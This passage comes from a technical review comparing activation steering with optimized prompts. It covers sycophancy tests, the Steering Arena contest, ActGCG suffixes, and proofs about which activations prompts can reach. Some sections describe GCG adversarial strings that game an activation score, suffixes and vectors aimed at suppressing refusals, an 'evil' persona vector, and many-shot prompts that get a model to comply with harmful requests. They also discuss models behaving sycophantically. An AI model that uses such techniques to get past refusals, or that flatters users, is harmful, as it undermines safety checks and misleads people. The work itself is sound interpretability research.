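Saini and colleagues' measurements inside the models don't resolve this. SAEGA concentrated the activations near zero on the sycophancy direction, while RESGA and the steering vector moved the average but left a wide spread. SAEGA also kept the model's preference between "A" and "B" near zero in every layer. A model with no basis for choosing an answer could produce the same measurements, and they describe the resulting behaviour as statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

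The random-direction ablation doesn't rule out token priming, because the persona direction may contain information about the answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues demonstrated this with steering vectors in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). They built directions from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the meanings to different letters while keeping the directions fixed.

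With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer by 4.63 relative to the alternative. After the letters were changed to A for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", steering still moved the model by 3.00 towards the old letter. Its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33, slightly in the wrong direction.

Gao and colleagues found this mainly in later layers, and their models included the Llama and Qwen models that Saini and colleagues used. RESGA and SAEGA read layer 25 in both, which is about four-fifths of the way through Llama and nine-tenths of the way through Qwen. On a different dataset of moral judgements, though, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. Whether the problem affects RESGA depends partly on how evenly the letters are divided between its two sets of labelled examples.

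### From choosing an answer to holding a conversation

A two-choice test ignores everything a model might say except the two listed answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, makes this explicit in the formula for measuring a behaviour:

score = p(answer with the trait) / [p(answer with the trait) + p(answer without it)]

If a model gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 1% and the frank answer 3%, its score is 0.25, which suggests it is fairly frank. But the other 96% of the probability is on other words, and in a conversation the model would most likely begin with one of those. It might begin by praising the user's insight and never give the frank answer.

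Effects that are stable within one test format can fail to carry over to another. Raj tested steering vectors for seven behaviours on four models, including the Llama and Qwen models above. The effects on new two-choice questions closely matched those on the questions used to choose the settings, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but they transferred unevenly to free text. Gao and colleagues collected 918 open-ended answers from Llama 2 models steered for sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, and also found that two-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions about the same steering vector.

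Shuffling the answer letters would be a first improvement. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) does this on TruthfulQA, averaging results over three random assignments of A and B. A prompt that only made the model answer "B" would then score about 50%, showing that it doesn't reduce hallucination. On sycophancy, however, 50% is the target, so the same prompt would look perfect. Asking every question twice, with the user holding opposite opinions, would be a better check. A model with a view of its own should give the same answer both times, whichever letter it has.

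To show that a persona has changed, the model has to write its own replies. A rater who doesn't know which replies came from the steered model then has to score the trait and the quality of the text separately. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses separate ratings because strong steering often produces broken text, which a judge can mistake for the trait, as when nonsense looks like hallucination.

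Sycophancy also tends to emerge when a user pushes back, so testing for it takes more than one reply. *SPINE* (2026) describes a test with conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each new challenge is based on the model's last reply. This would be a much harder test for an eight-token prompt, because the prompt's effect might fade as the conversation grows.

Such tests need careful scoring too, because a model is sometimes right to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined SycEval, a test that counts how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure. Of 40 replies that one grader had marked as sycophantic, nine were valid corrections. Given the same replies, different graders marked anywhere from 40 to 93 as sycophantic. A prompt that stopped a model from ever backing down might score well on a crude version of this test but make the model worse for users.

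### Steering Arena

Steering Arena allows a more direct comparison between moving a model along a direction and changing what it writes. Soham Padia, a machine learning engineer and researcher, created this public contest in 2026. Players submit a short text, and a server measures how far it moves OLMo-3-32B along a "pro-human" direction. The contest uses a version of this open model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

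In *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, Padia describes how the direction came from 135 pairs of responses, in which one response showed more empathy, fairness or a similar value than the other. A simple classifier learned to separate their activations. The server places each submission before 16 neutral prompts and computes:

score = average of [cos(activation with the text, d) − cos(activation without it, d)]

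Here d is the pro-human direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between d and the activation at the last token. A text that raises the cosine from 0.02 to 0.06 on average scores +0.04. As in RESGA, increasing the activation's norm doesn't raise the score.

Padia checked whether the direction was just measuring a text's length or how positive it sounded, and found it nearly unrelated to both. In all six pairs of equally assertive sentences, such as one about confronting an issue with respect or with public humiliation, it ranked the kinder sentence higher. The direction therefore seems to track something about kindness, at least in the kinds of text Padia tried.

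Optimized strings still beat plain instructions by a wide margin. Odd sequences of punctuation had already outscored "be kind and honest" when Jesse Li, one of the players, attacked the contest with GCG and took first place. Padia later chose seven texts for a closer look, and these were their scores in the contest's second season:

| Text placed before the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Pro-human winner, an unreadable GCG string | +0.1077 |
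| Best readable pro-human entry, a plain kindness instruction | +0.0403 |
| Nonsense syllables | +0.0071 |
| Ordinary Italian text | +0.0014 |
| Explicit instruction to be cruel | −0.0274 |
| "You are two months old." | −0.0317 |
| Anti-human winner | −0.1291 |

The GCG string moved the model 2.7 times as far as the kindness instruction did. In the opposite direction, "You are two months old" scored as more anti-human than an instruction to be cruel, which is hard to explain if the score measures only how the model will treat people.

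One reason may be that a text moves the activations in many directions at once. Padia compared each entry's movement along d with its movement along random directions, using a measure with a maximum of 71.6. When the contest had about 170 entries, none scored above 2.0. Even the best texts mostly moved the activations in directions unrelated to d.

The layer a direction comes from also matters. Padia extracted directions from five of OLMo's 64 layers, and all five perfectly separated new pro-human and anti-human responses. But steering the model by adding them to its activations worked cleanly at layer 24, became unstable at high strength at layer 32, and did almost nothing at layers 40 and 48. A prompt could therefore move the model along a direction that classifies text perfectly and still not affect its behaviour.

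For the third season, Steering Arena averaged the score over layers 19, 23, 27 and 31, partly to make it harder to exploit a single layer. This hardly changed the rankings. When Padia rescored all 618 entries from the second season, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the old one, and the GCG string still came first. A second, more selective score used more widely spaced layers and kept only the weakest result. Its top 20 included ten readable English texts, while the top 20 by the main score included none.

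### What the winning string did to the model's writing

The GCG search had used only activations, so the winning string could have raised the score without affecting the text. Steering Arena tested this with 50 sentence openings about everyday friction, such as "When the new hire made a mistake, I". OLMo continued each one for 40 tokens, once without added text and once after each of the seven texts above. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and one person then compared the continuations without knowing which was which. Each comparison ran in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same in both.

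The string made the continuations kinder. The human rater preferred them in 14 comparisons and the originals in two. DeepSeek's rating of their kindness rose by 0.56 and Claude's by 0.80. Only one of the 50 continuations got stuck repeating itself, compared with 14 or 12 of the originals, depending on which model judged them. The nonsense and the Italian text had no clear effect, so adding just any odd text wasn't enough.

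This was the only text on which all three raters agreed. The kindness instruction didn't produce an equally consistent result, perhaps partly because the model had no instruction training. The string's success on OLMo doesn't mean it would beat an instruction on a chat model, which would probably respond much better to a plain request.

Padia has since corrected some of these results. The original increases in kindness were 0.87 and 0.91, but the raters had scored the unprompted continuations again for every comparison, and their scores for the same text changed. DeepSeek gave the same 50 continuations an average of 2.77 when they appeared beside the pro-human winner's, and 3.39 beside the anti-human winner's. Using one fixed set of ratings reduced every effect by 13% to 37% but didn't reverse any.

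In a larger correction, Padia withdrew an initial finding that the highest-scoring anti-human string made the model less kind by 0.86. The string mostly disrupted the model's writing. One judge classified 39 of its 50 continuations as stuck in repetition, and the other classified 30 that way. The human rater called these continuations kinder than the originals by 14 to 3, apparently because empty text seems less unkind than a harsh opinion.

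The language-model judges agreed with the human rater on 81% of coherent continuations and 42% of broken ones. This supports rating text quality separately and is a reason for caution about any test that uses a language model to judge the effects of a strong prompt.

Padia also withdrew an earlier warning that other ways of computing the direction from the same examples gave quite different directions, with cosines of only 0.40 to 0.44. In a later test, planned in advance, a plain difference of means behaved the same as the classifier's direction, so the way the direction was computed doesn't seem to explain the contest's results.

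The evidence for the pro-human string is still narrow, because all 50 openings involved dealing with other people, where kindness was already relevant. The string also contains words such as "hurt", "calm" and "misunderstanding", which could set a gentle tone by themselves. The effect remained after Padia excluded continuations that repeated those words, but nobody has tried the string with its tokens in a different order.

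Padia also hasn't run the search towards a random direction and tested the resulting text in the same way. Earlier research found that optimizing tokens for a random internal target can change behaviour just as much as optimizing for the intended one. Saini and colleagues' random-direction ablation doesn't replace this test, because their models only had to choose between two answers.

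## Whether text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector

A prompt can move a model along a persona direction without producing the same activation as a steering vector. RESGA considers only the direction of an activation, and even the best texts in Steering Arena moved the model mostly in directions unrelated to kindness. Replacing a vector with text is a stricter goal, and two results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it is possible. Akar found suffixes that made a model answer in German about as reliably as a steering vector did. Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt produces a steered activation.

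Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "reproduce". A prompt might put the model in exactly the same internal state as the vector, in a nearby state, or in a different state that leads to the same answer. The proof is about exactly the same state, Akar's search looks for a nearby one, and the German test measures only behaviour.

### Searching for a suffix that matches a steered state

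Akar's method, ActGCG, uses GCG's token-swapping search to find a prompt that brings the model's activations close to the steered activations, instead of one that makes a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is how to", more likely.

It compares activations at the chat-template tokens, which are the fixed markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt, and the reply begins right after them. They also come after the suffix, so attention can carry the suffix's influence to them. The method works like this:

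1. Run the plain prompt, add αv at every chat-template position in four layers, and record the resulting activations as the target.
2. Append a candidate suffix to the prompt, run the model without steering, and record the activations at the same places.
3. Compute the loss, which is the total squared distance between the two sets of activations.
4. Swap tokens to lower the loss, and repeat for 250 steps.

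If a is an activation with the suffix and t is the corresponding target, the loss for a suffix s is:

L(s) = Σ ‖a − t‖², summed over the four layers and all the chat-template positions

Each layer has its own steering vector. Akar used layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B. The suffix has 20 tokens and starts as a row of x's.

This loss is stricter than cosine similarity because it also penalizes differences in length. Suppose the target is (5, 3), one suffix gives (4, 3) and another gives (10, 6). The second has the higher cosine similarity because it points in exactly the same direction as the target. But its squared distance from the target is 25 + 9 = 34, while the first suffix's is 1.

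### How often the models answered in German

To build the German vector, Akar took questions and answers from Dolly, a public set of instructions, and subtracted the mean activation on the English versions from the mean on the German ones. The test used 30 other English prompts, with a separate suffix optimized for each. A reply counted as a success if a language-detection program labelled it German and it didn't just repeat itself. These are the success rates at α = 2:

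| Method | Gemma-2-2B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the chat-template positions | 90.0 | – |
| ActGCG | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Ordinary GCG | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| Cosine loss at the chat-template positions | 53.3 | – |
| Cosine loss at the last prompt token | 40.0 | – |
| Soft suffix | 93.3 | 70.0 |

On Gemma, the suffixes failed on one more prompt than the vector did. ActGCG also reached 100% on Llama-3.2-3B and 96.7% on Qwen3-4B. With 30 prompts, a rate near 87% has a standard error of about six points, so the gap between ActGCG and ordinary GCG is clear on Gemma but modest on Qwen.

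The comparison probably favors ActGCG slightly. Akar chose α = 2 by comparing success rates on the same 30 prompts. At α = 1, ActGCG's success rate was only 53.3% on Gemma and 80.0% on Qwen. Ordinary GCG used a single target phrase, "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"), and Akar notes that trying several phrases would have made the comparison fairer.

Akar never scored a more important baseline, the plain request "Please answer in German" on its own. The search used this request only as an alternative starting point, in place of the x's. Starting from it left the results unchanged on Gemma and Llama and lowered them slightly on the two Qwen models, from 96.7% to 90.0% and 93.3%. The search has no fluency penalty, so it can break up a sensible sentence as it swaps tokens.

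Chat models usually obey a request to answer in another language, so the plain sentence might well have matched or beaten every suffix in the table. The finding that a suffix chosen only for its activations can bring about the behaviour still holds. But a trait that is hard to request in words would be a better test, because it was already known that some text can make a chat model write German. On the only other behaviour Akar tried, suppressing refusals, the suffixes did worse.

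### Soft suffixes and vectors recovered from text

Akar also optimized soft suffixes, made of 20 free vectors, with the same loss. At α = 1, this raised success from 53.3% to 96.7% on Gemma and from 80.0% to 93.3% on Qwen. Restricting the suffix to tokens from the vocabulary therefore seriously limits success, at least at that strength.

At α = 2, however, the soft suffix's score on Qwen dropped to 70.0%, largely because the model returned empty replies. Akar suggests that the vector was too strong and drove the activations to values the model couldn't decode. Suffixes made of real tokens scored 96.7% with the same target, perhaps because they couldn't match the target as closely. So a soft suffix suggests how low the loss can go, but its score isn't an upper limit on how well the model will behave.

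Akar tried to turn soft suffixes back into text by replacing each free vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary, but none of the replies were in German.

Akar also derived a vector from the optimized suffixes. For each of Gemma's 30 suffixes, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, again at the chat-template positions. Adding the average of these differences to the model's activations produced German replies to 66.7% of the prompts at α = 1 and 80.0% at α = 2. The suffixes had therefore moved the activations along a shared direction that works as a steering vector.

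Using each prompt's own difference worked less well, with 50.0% at α = 1 and 63.3% at α = 2. This is a little surprising, because α = 1 adds back just what that prompt's suffix changed. The result is possibly lower because the model can attend directly to the suffix while it writes its reply. The recovered vector affects only the chat-template positions, so it would miss that part of the suffix's effect.

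### One suffix for many prompts, and a rewrite halfway

A separate search for every question would be impractical, so Akar also trained universal suffixes on the summed loss over 20 prompts. On 30 new prompts, these suffixes produced German replies 73.3% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, 80.0% with Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% with Llama-3.2-3B.

The suffixes were still mostly unreadable. To fix this, Akar stopped the search after 125 of its 250 steps and asked a larger language model to rewrite the suffix as coherent text of the same length. The search then continued from the rewritten version. These are the results for suffixes trained on Gemma-2-2B, including their success on an older model of the same size and a larger one:

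| Rewriter | New prompts (%) | On Gemma-1.1-2B (%) | On Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |

The rewrite made a very large difference on the larger model. The comparison slightly understates that difference, because Akar tested transfer on the 20 training prompts for the unrewritten suffix and on the 30 new prompts for the rewritten ones. In the other two model families, suffixes transferred fairly well without a rewrite. The Qwen suffix worked on 95.0% of prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60.0% with the larger Qwen3-4B, and the Llama suffix worked on 95.0% with Llama-3.2-1B.

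Rewriting only at the end was less reliable. On Gemma, success was 70.0% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and 0% with Llama-3.1-8B, so the search after the rewrite seems to repair damage the rewriter does.

The rewrite doesn't seem to work by matching the activations better. It sharply raised the loss, which by the end of the run was not noticeably lower than without a rewrite. Akar thinks the new starting point helps the search explore. Another possibility is that the readable suffix contains something close to a request for German, which any related model would understand. In that case, the best suffixes would work as ordinary instructions, not as copies of a steering vector.

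### Why a steered state almost never belongs to a prompt

Mishra and colleagues argue that nearly all of activation space consists of what they call "holes", points that no prompt reaches. A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and each produces a single activation at a given layer and position. But activations are vectors of real numbers, so the space contains infinitely many points.

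Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, accepts prompts of one or two tokens, and represents each prompt with an activation that is a single number. Its 3 + 9 = 12 prompts produce at most 12 different activations. Adding a steering vector of 0.7 to one of these activations gives another only if the two are exactly 0.7 apart. If the steering vector is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals the difference between any two of the activations is zero.

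A real steering vector comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. The proof handles this with a technique from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025), which shows that two different prompts almost never give the same last-token activation. The paper treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case.

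A model with random starting weights therefore has no chance of beginning on that curve, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that gradient descent doesn't move it there. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a steered activation and a natural one. Their theorem for difference-of-means vectors requires the following:

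- The model's components are real-analytic, which allows common activation functions such as GELU.
- Its starting weights come from a continuous distribution, and its training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- Each of the two sets of examples contains at least two prompts.
- The prompts differ in length, and there is no position at which every prompt in a set has the same token.

The requirement for two prompts excludes cases where a prompt can reproduce the steered activation. For example, with one sycophantic activation (3, 4) and one frank activation (1, 1), the steering vector is (2, 3). Adding it to the frank activation gives the sycophantic activation (3, 4), which a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues address such cases with another theorem, which shows that even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one position, the steered and natural activations almost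 surely differ at the next.

They say that the last condition holds for all practical sets of examples. As worded, it fails for most chat models, because their templates put the same markers at the start of every prompt. This is probably a flaw in the wording more than in the result. In the part of the proof about the final token, the problem arises only if every prompt with the trait ends in one token and every prompt without it ends in another.

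The bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is. It would still hold if some prompt came within a billionth of the steered state, a difference that would hardly affect the output. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Mishra and colleagues leave both near matches and rounding in compressed models to future work.

### Trying to turn steered activations back into text

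To see whether the gap is large in practice, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from steered activations using SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. A model's activation at one position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover a prompt one token at a time. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. A prompt of N tokens takes at most N passes through the vocabulary, whereas trying every possible prompt would be infeasible.

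Mishra and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used ten prompts with a vector that suppresses refusal and ten with an "evil" persona vector. SipIt recovered the original prompts from all the unsteered activations. With the steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, because even the closest token's activation was far from the target.

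Taking the nearest token at each position usually gave back the original prompt, even with a large steering coefficient, and the model responded as it would without steering. Steering seems to move the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them closer to any other prompt of the same length.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because SipIt assumes that the unknown prompt has the same length as the original. At the first position, a natural activation depends on a single token, so the only candidates are the individual tokens in the vocabulary. SipIt's failure shows that none of them produces the steered state there, but it doesn't test whether a longer text placed before the question could.

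In the second experiment, which used longer texts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of the model complying with harmful requests before a new request. They then measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones at the positions of the request and the reply. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often complied with the new request, but the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as more were added. On the other models, the distance did not shrink either, though it rose only a little.

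So the examples and the vector had a similar effect on behaviour through different internal states. The total distance between those states doesn't show how they differ, because a long prefix changes an activation in many ways, such as by introducing new topics. The examples could have moved the activation along the refusal vector and much further in other directions.

### Copied text, GEPA and soft prefixes

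An appendix by Mishra and colleagues describes three smaller attempts. In the clearest one, they showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations while writing the copy still didn't match the steered ones, so producing identical text doesn't show that a model is in an identical state.

They also tried GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt to improve its results. When steered replies were the goal, GEPA tended to produce prompts with instructions on what to say. One prompt included the opening of the steered reply and an instruction not to refuse, but the model still refused.

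The last attempt was prefix tuning, a version of soft prompting that places free vectors before the user's text. Mishra and colleagues tried 1 to 15 of them and couldn't reproduce the steered replies. Akar's soft suffixes worked on more than 90% of prompts in three of four settings, but the tasks and model sizes were different, and making a model write in German is much easier than making it produce one particular reply.

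The non-surjectivity theorem doesn't cover soft prompts, because its counting argument doesn't apply to continuous inputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves something close to the opposite, that a GPT-style transformer can almost always produce any chosen output vectors if its input can be any sequence of vectors.

The reason lies in how a layer adds its result to its input. Most modern models rescale the input x to a standard size, written LN(x), before a layer processes it:

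output = x + f(LN(x))

A layer produces a chosen output y when its input x equals y − f(LN(x)). Because LN(x) is bounded, f(LN(x)) is too, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists for every y. The same is true of a stack of these layers.

Jiang and Haghtalab stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee an efficient way to find the input. The theorem also assumes that every input vector can be chosen freely. A soft suffix leaves the user's words and the chat template unchanged, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suffix can match Akar's target exactly.

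### What a nearby state is worth

The steering that Mishra and colleagues analyse is also harder to imitate than Akar's. They add the vector at every position, including the user's words and each new word of the reply. A suffix can't affect the activations at the user's words, because those words come before it. Akar avoids the problem by steering only at the chat-template positions.

A prefix comes before the user's words, so it can affect how the model processes them. In one of Akar's experiments on Gemma, prefixes optimized to match a vector added only at the chat-template positions produced German replies 60.0% of the time at α = 2. The rate fell to 33.3% when the target also included the vector's effect on the user's words. Text seems to work less well when it has to match more of the model's state.

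However, steering at a few positions may be enough for many purposes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. If a few positions are enough, a text that imitates steering just before the reply could be a useful substitute.

Zhu and Zhu also approach the equivalence from the other side and ask when a vector can stand in for a prompt. They consider one attention head, a part of the model that takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose the head reads these values:

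| Token | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All other tokens together | 4 | 1 |
| Last token of the question | 1 | 2 |
| Added prompt token | 3 | 6 |

With the added token, the head outputs (4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6) / 8 = 3. Without it, the head gives the same output if steering changes the question's last token to a weight of 4 and a value of 5, since (4×1 + 4×5) / 8 = 3. The edited token then contributes as much to the sum as the original last token and the added token did together. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition on the head, a steering vector with this effect always exists.

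But the match depends on which token is attending. A later token might give the question's last token a weight of 3 and the prompt token a weight of 1. With the prompt, the output would be (4×1 + 3×2 + 1×6) / 8 = 2, and the same edit would generally no longer match it. Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most proportional to the attending token's distance from a set of cases where the match is exact. Tests on OLMo 3 7B were consistent with this, and longer prompts were generally harder to match. Zhu and Zhu don't claim an equivalence for the whole model, because the proof holds the other activations fixed and covers one head in one layer at a time.

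The steered state may also be the wrong target for an optimized prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but mixed up the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a steering vector at one layer partly restored the behaviour that correct examples would have produced.

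The vector didn't achieve its effect by recreating the state that correct examples produce. It was 77 times as large as the typical difference between the two natural states in the Qwen model, and 26 times as large in the Llama model. It did very little when scaled down to the size of that difference. Inserting the natural activation from the correct prompt at that one layer had less than 2% of the effect of inserting it at all the remaining layers. A good prompt seems to work through small changes across many layers, while the vector makes one very large change. Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, chosen because steering worked well on them.

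Other work also suggests that strong steering moves activations outside the region that ordinary text produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes natural activations for concepts such as the days of the week as lying along a curved surface, or manifold. It reports that adding a vector moves activations in a straight line through the inside of the curve, so the model's answers can jump between days that aren't next to each other, while following the curve changes them smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly attributes the decline in quality under strong steering to activations moving further from the manifold.

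If this is right, a prompt should not aim to copy a strongly steered state, even if it could, because it would also copy the damage that steering causes. The soft suffixes that made Qwen give empty responses may be an example. An optimized prompt may do better by producing the behaviour through different activations, in which case the activation loss is useful mainly for guiding the search. Akar likewise calls matching the activations a useful proxy but not a guarantee.

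### Prompts and vectors as changes of belief

Prompts and vectors might still be similar at a more abstract level. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) proposes that both change how strongly a model "believes" that a concept applies, for example that it should answer as a narcissist. In this account, steering changes the model's prior belief, the one it has before it sees any evidence, while examples in the prompt add evidence.

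The two effects add up if belief is expressed as log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For steering strength m and N examples:

log odds = b + a·m + c·Nᵏ

Here b is the model's initial belief, a and c measure how much steering and examples matter, and k is an exponent below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. Suppose b = −4, a = 2, c = 1 and k = 0.5. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is then:

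| Examples | No steering | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

The persona reaches a 50% probability after 16 examples without steering, and after four with steering at m = 1. Near 50%, a small change in the prompt or the vector can cause a large change in behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The model answered yes-or-no questions after up to 128 examples. "Yes" fitted the persona on half the questions and "No" on the other half, so a preference for one word couldn't produce the result. After fitting the four constants, they predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results. They also predicted how many examples it would take for answers that fitted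 the persona to become more likely than those that didn't, with a correlation of 0.97.

This is good evidence that the two methods trade off in a regular way. It implies that some amount of text can match the effect of moderate steering on the answers, which is encouraging for optimized prompts. However, the formula describes averages over many prompts and fits individual prompts less well. It fails when steering is very strong, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The text in these experiments consisted of examples, so nobody knows whether a short optimized string would follow the same curve.

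Mishra and colleagues accept the belief account as a useful abstraction but deny that it makes steering and prompting equivalent inside the model. Steering can reach states that no set of examples can, and in their experiment, adding examples led further from the steered state. This counts against the idea that a vector and a prompt set the same internal quantity in the same way, but it doesn't affect the account's predictions, which are about the model's answers.

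Zhu and Zhu raise a related question about why a brief edit has a lasting effect. The edit might change a persistent, belief-like state, or it might change only the first few words of the reply, which the model then reads and continues. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

A test of beliefs about a coin suggests that the difference can show up in behaviour too. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model predicts from how much new evidence it takes to change the prediction. An ideal observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first observer raises the estimate for the following toss to 60%, and the second raises it only to about 51%.

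Li and colleagues used a steering vector to give models the prediction they would have made after reading a long record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses were enough to undo the vector's effect, although a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a third model, which has a different architecture, the effect persisted after the new tosses. Li and colleagues conclude that models recover the strength of a belief by rereading the text instead of storing it with the answer, and that a vector gives them no text to reread.

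A prompt and a vector that produce the same first answer could therefore diverge as a conversation continues. A suffix stays in the context, where the model can attend to it again, so its effect might even last longer than that of the brief edit it imitates. Akar's German test scored only one reply to each prompt, so it can't show whether this happens.

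## Prompting and activation steering compared when each is done well

An optimized prompt is worth searching for only if it works better than an instruction someone could simply write. Saini and colleagues' baselines can't show whether it does, because their manual prompts were as short as "Answer honestly" and their steering baseline was a single dense vector. When other researchers have put more effort into both approaches, prompting has usually performed better, but the gap depends heavily on the behaviour, and steering methods from 2026 have closed much of it.

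### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. It tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer sampled from a public list of SAE feature descriptions. A typical description is "programming code contains syntactic errors". The steering methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, and this instruction was placed before the user's request.

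The models then answered everyday requests, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, so is the score, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the request. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every steering vector, picked the best one on half of the requests and reported its score on the other half.

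| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting beat every steering method in all four settings. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, which trains one direction on examples, came close on the smaller model. On the larger model, prompting did much better than everything else, including fine-tuning.

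A second test measured how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The difference of means had the highest average score, 0.942 out of 1, and a linear classifier scored 0.940. The classifier's direction scored only 0.098 when used for steering. Padia found the same gap in Steering Arena, where some directions classified texts perfectly but hardly steered the model.

The task probably suits prompting, since an instruction can name the concept outright. Wu and colleagues also note that the feature descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so they are quite unlike persona traits. Stanford NLP's AxBench leaderboard has no entry for a gradient-searched prompt. Its top entry, the steering method HyperSteer, averages 0.917 against 0.894 for prompting, but HyperSteer has scores for only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's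 lead is very small.

### Better-chosen SAE features

SAE features did so badly on AxBench that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected a problem with their labels, which a language model had written and some of which may not have matched what the features do. Instead of these labels, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag, dropped those with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

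In one successful example from this benchmark, a model steered with a feature labelled "alcohol" was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking, which earned it 1.5 points.

With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on Gemma-2-9B. This large improvement gives some support to SAEGA's way of selecting features. But LoRA scored only about 0.6 on that model, and prompting still did better than the features. The pipeline starts from the features and finds topics that fit them, so it may not help someone who already has a concept in mind. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with it. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful for research than in production.

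### A prompt's effect written as an activation edit

If prompts work better than vectors, a vector might improve by imitating a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a prompt does. They took a reply that the model had written under a steering prompt, then ran that same reply through the model with the prompt and without it. At a given layer, the prompt's effect on token i is:

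Δᵢ = (activation with the prompt) − (activation without it)

Any prompt can be written as a form of activation steering that adds Δᵢ, the prompted activation minus the unprompted one, at each token i. For a prompt that made Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, including those the prompt hardly affects.

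Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt steering replacement (PSR) models keep a single direction z for each layer but calculate the strength separately for each token:

h ← h + α · λ(h) · z

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

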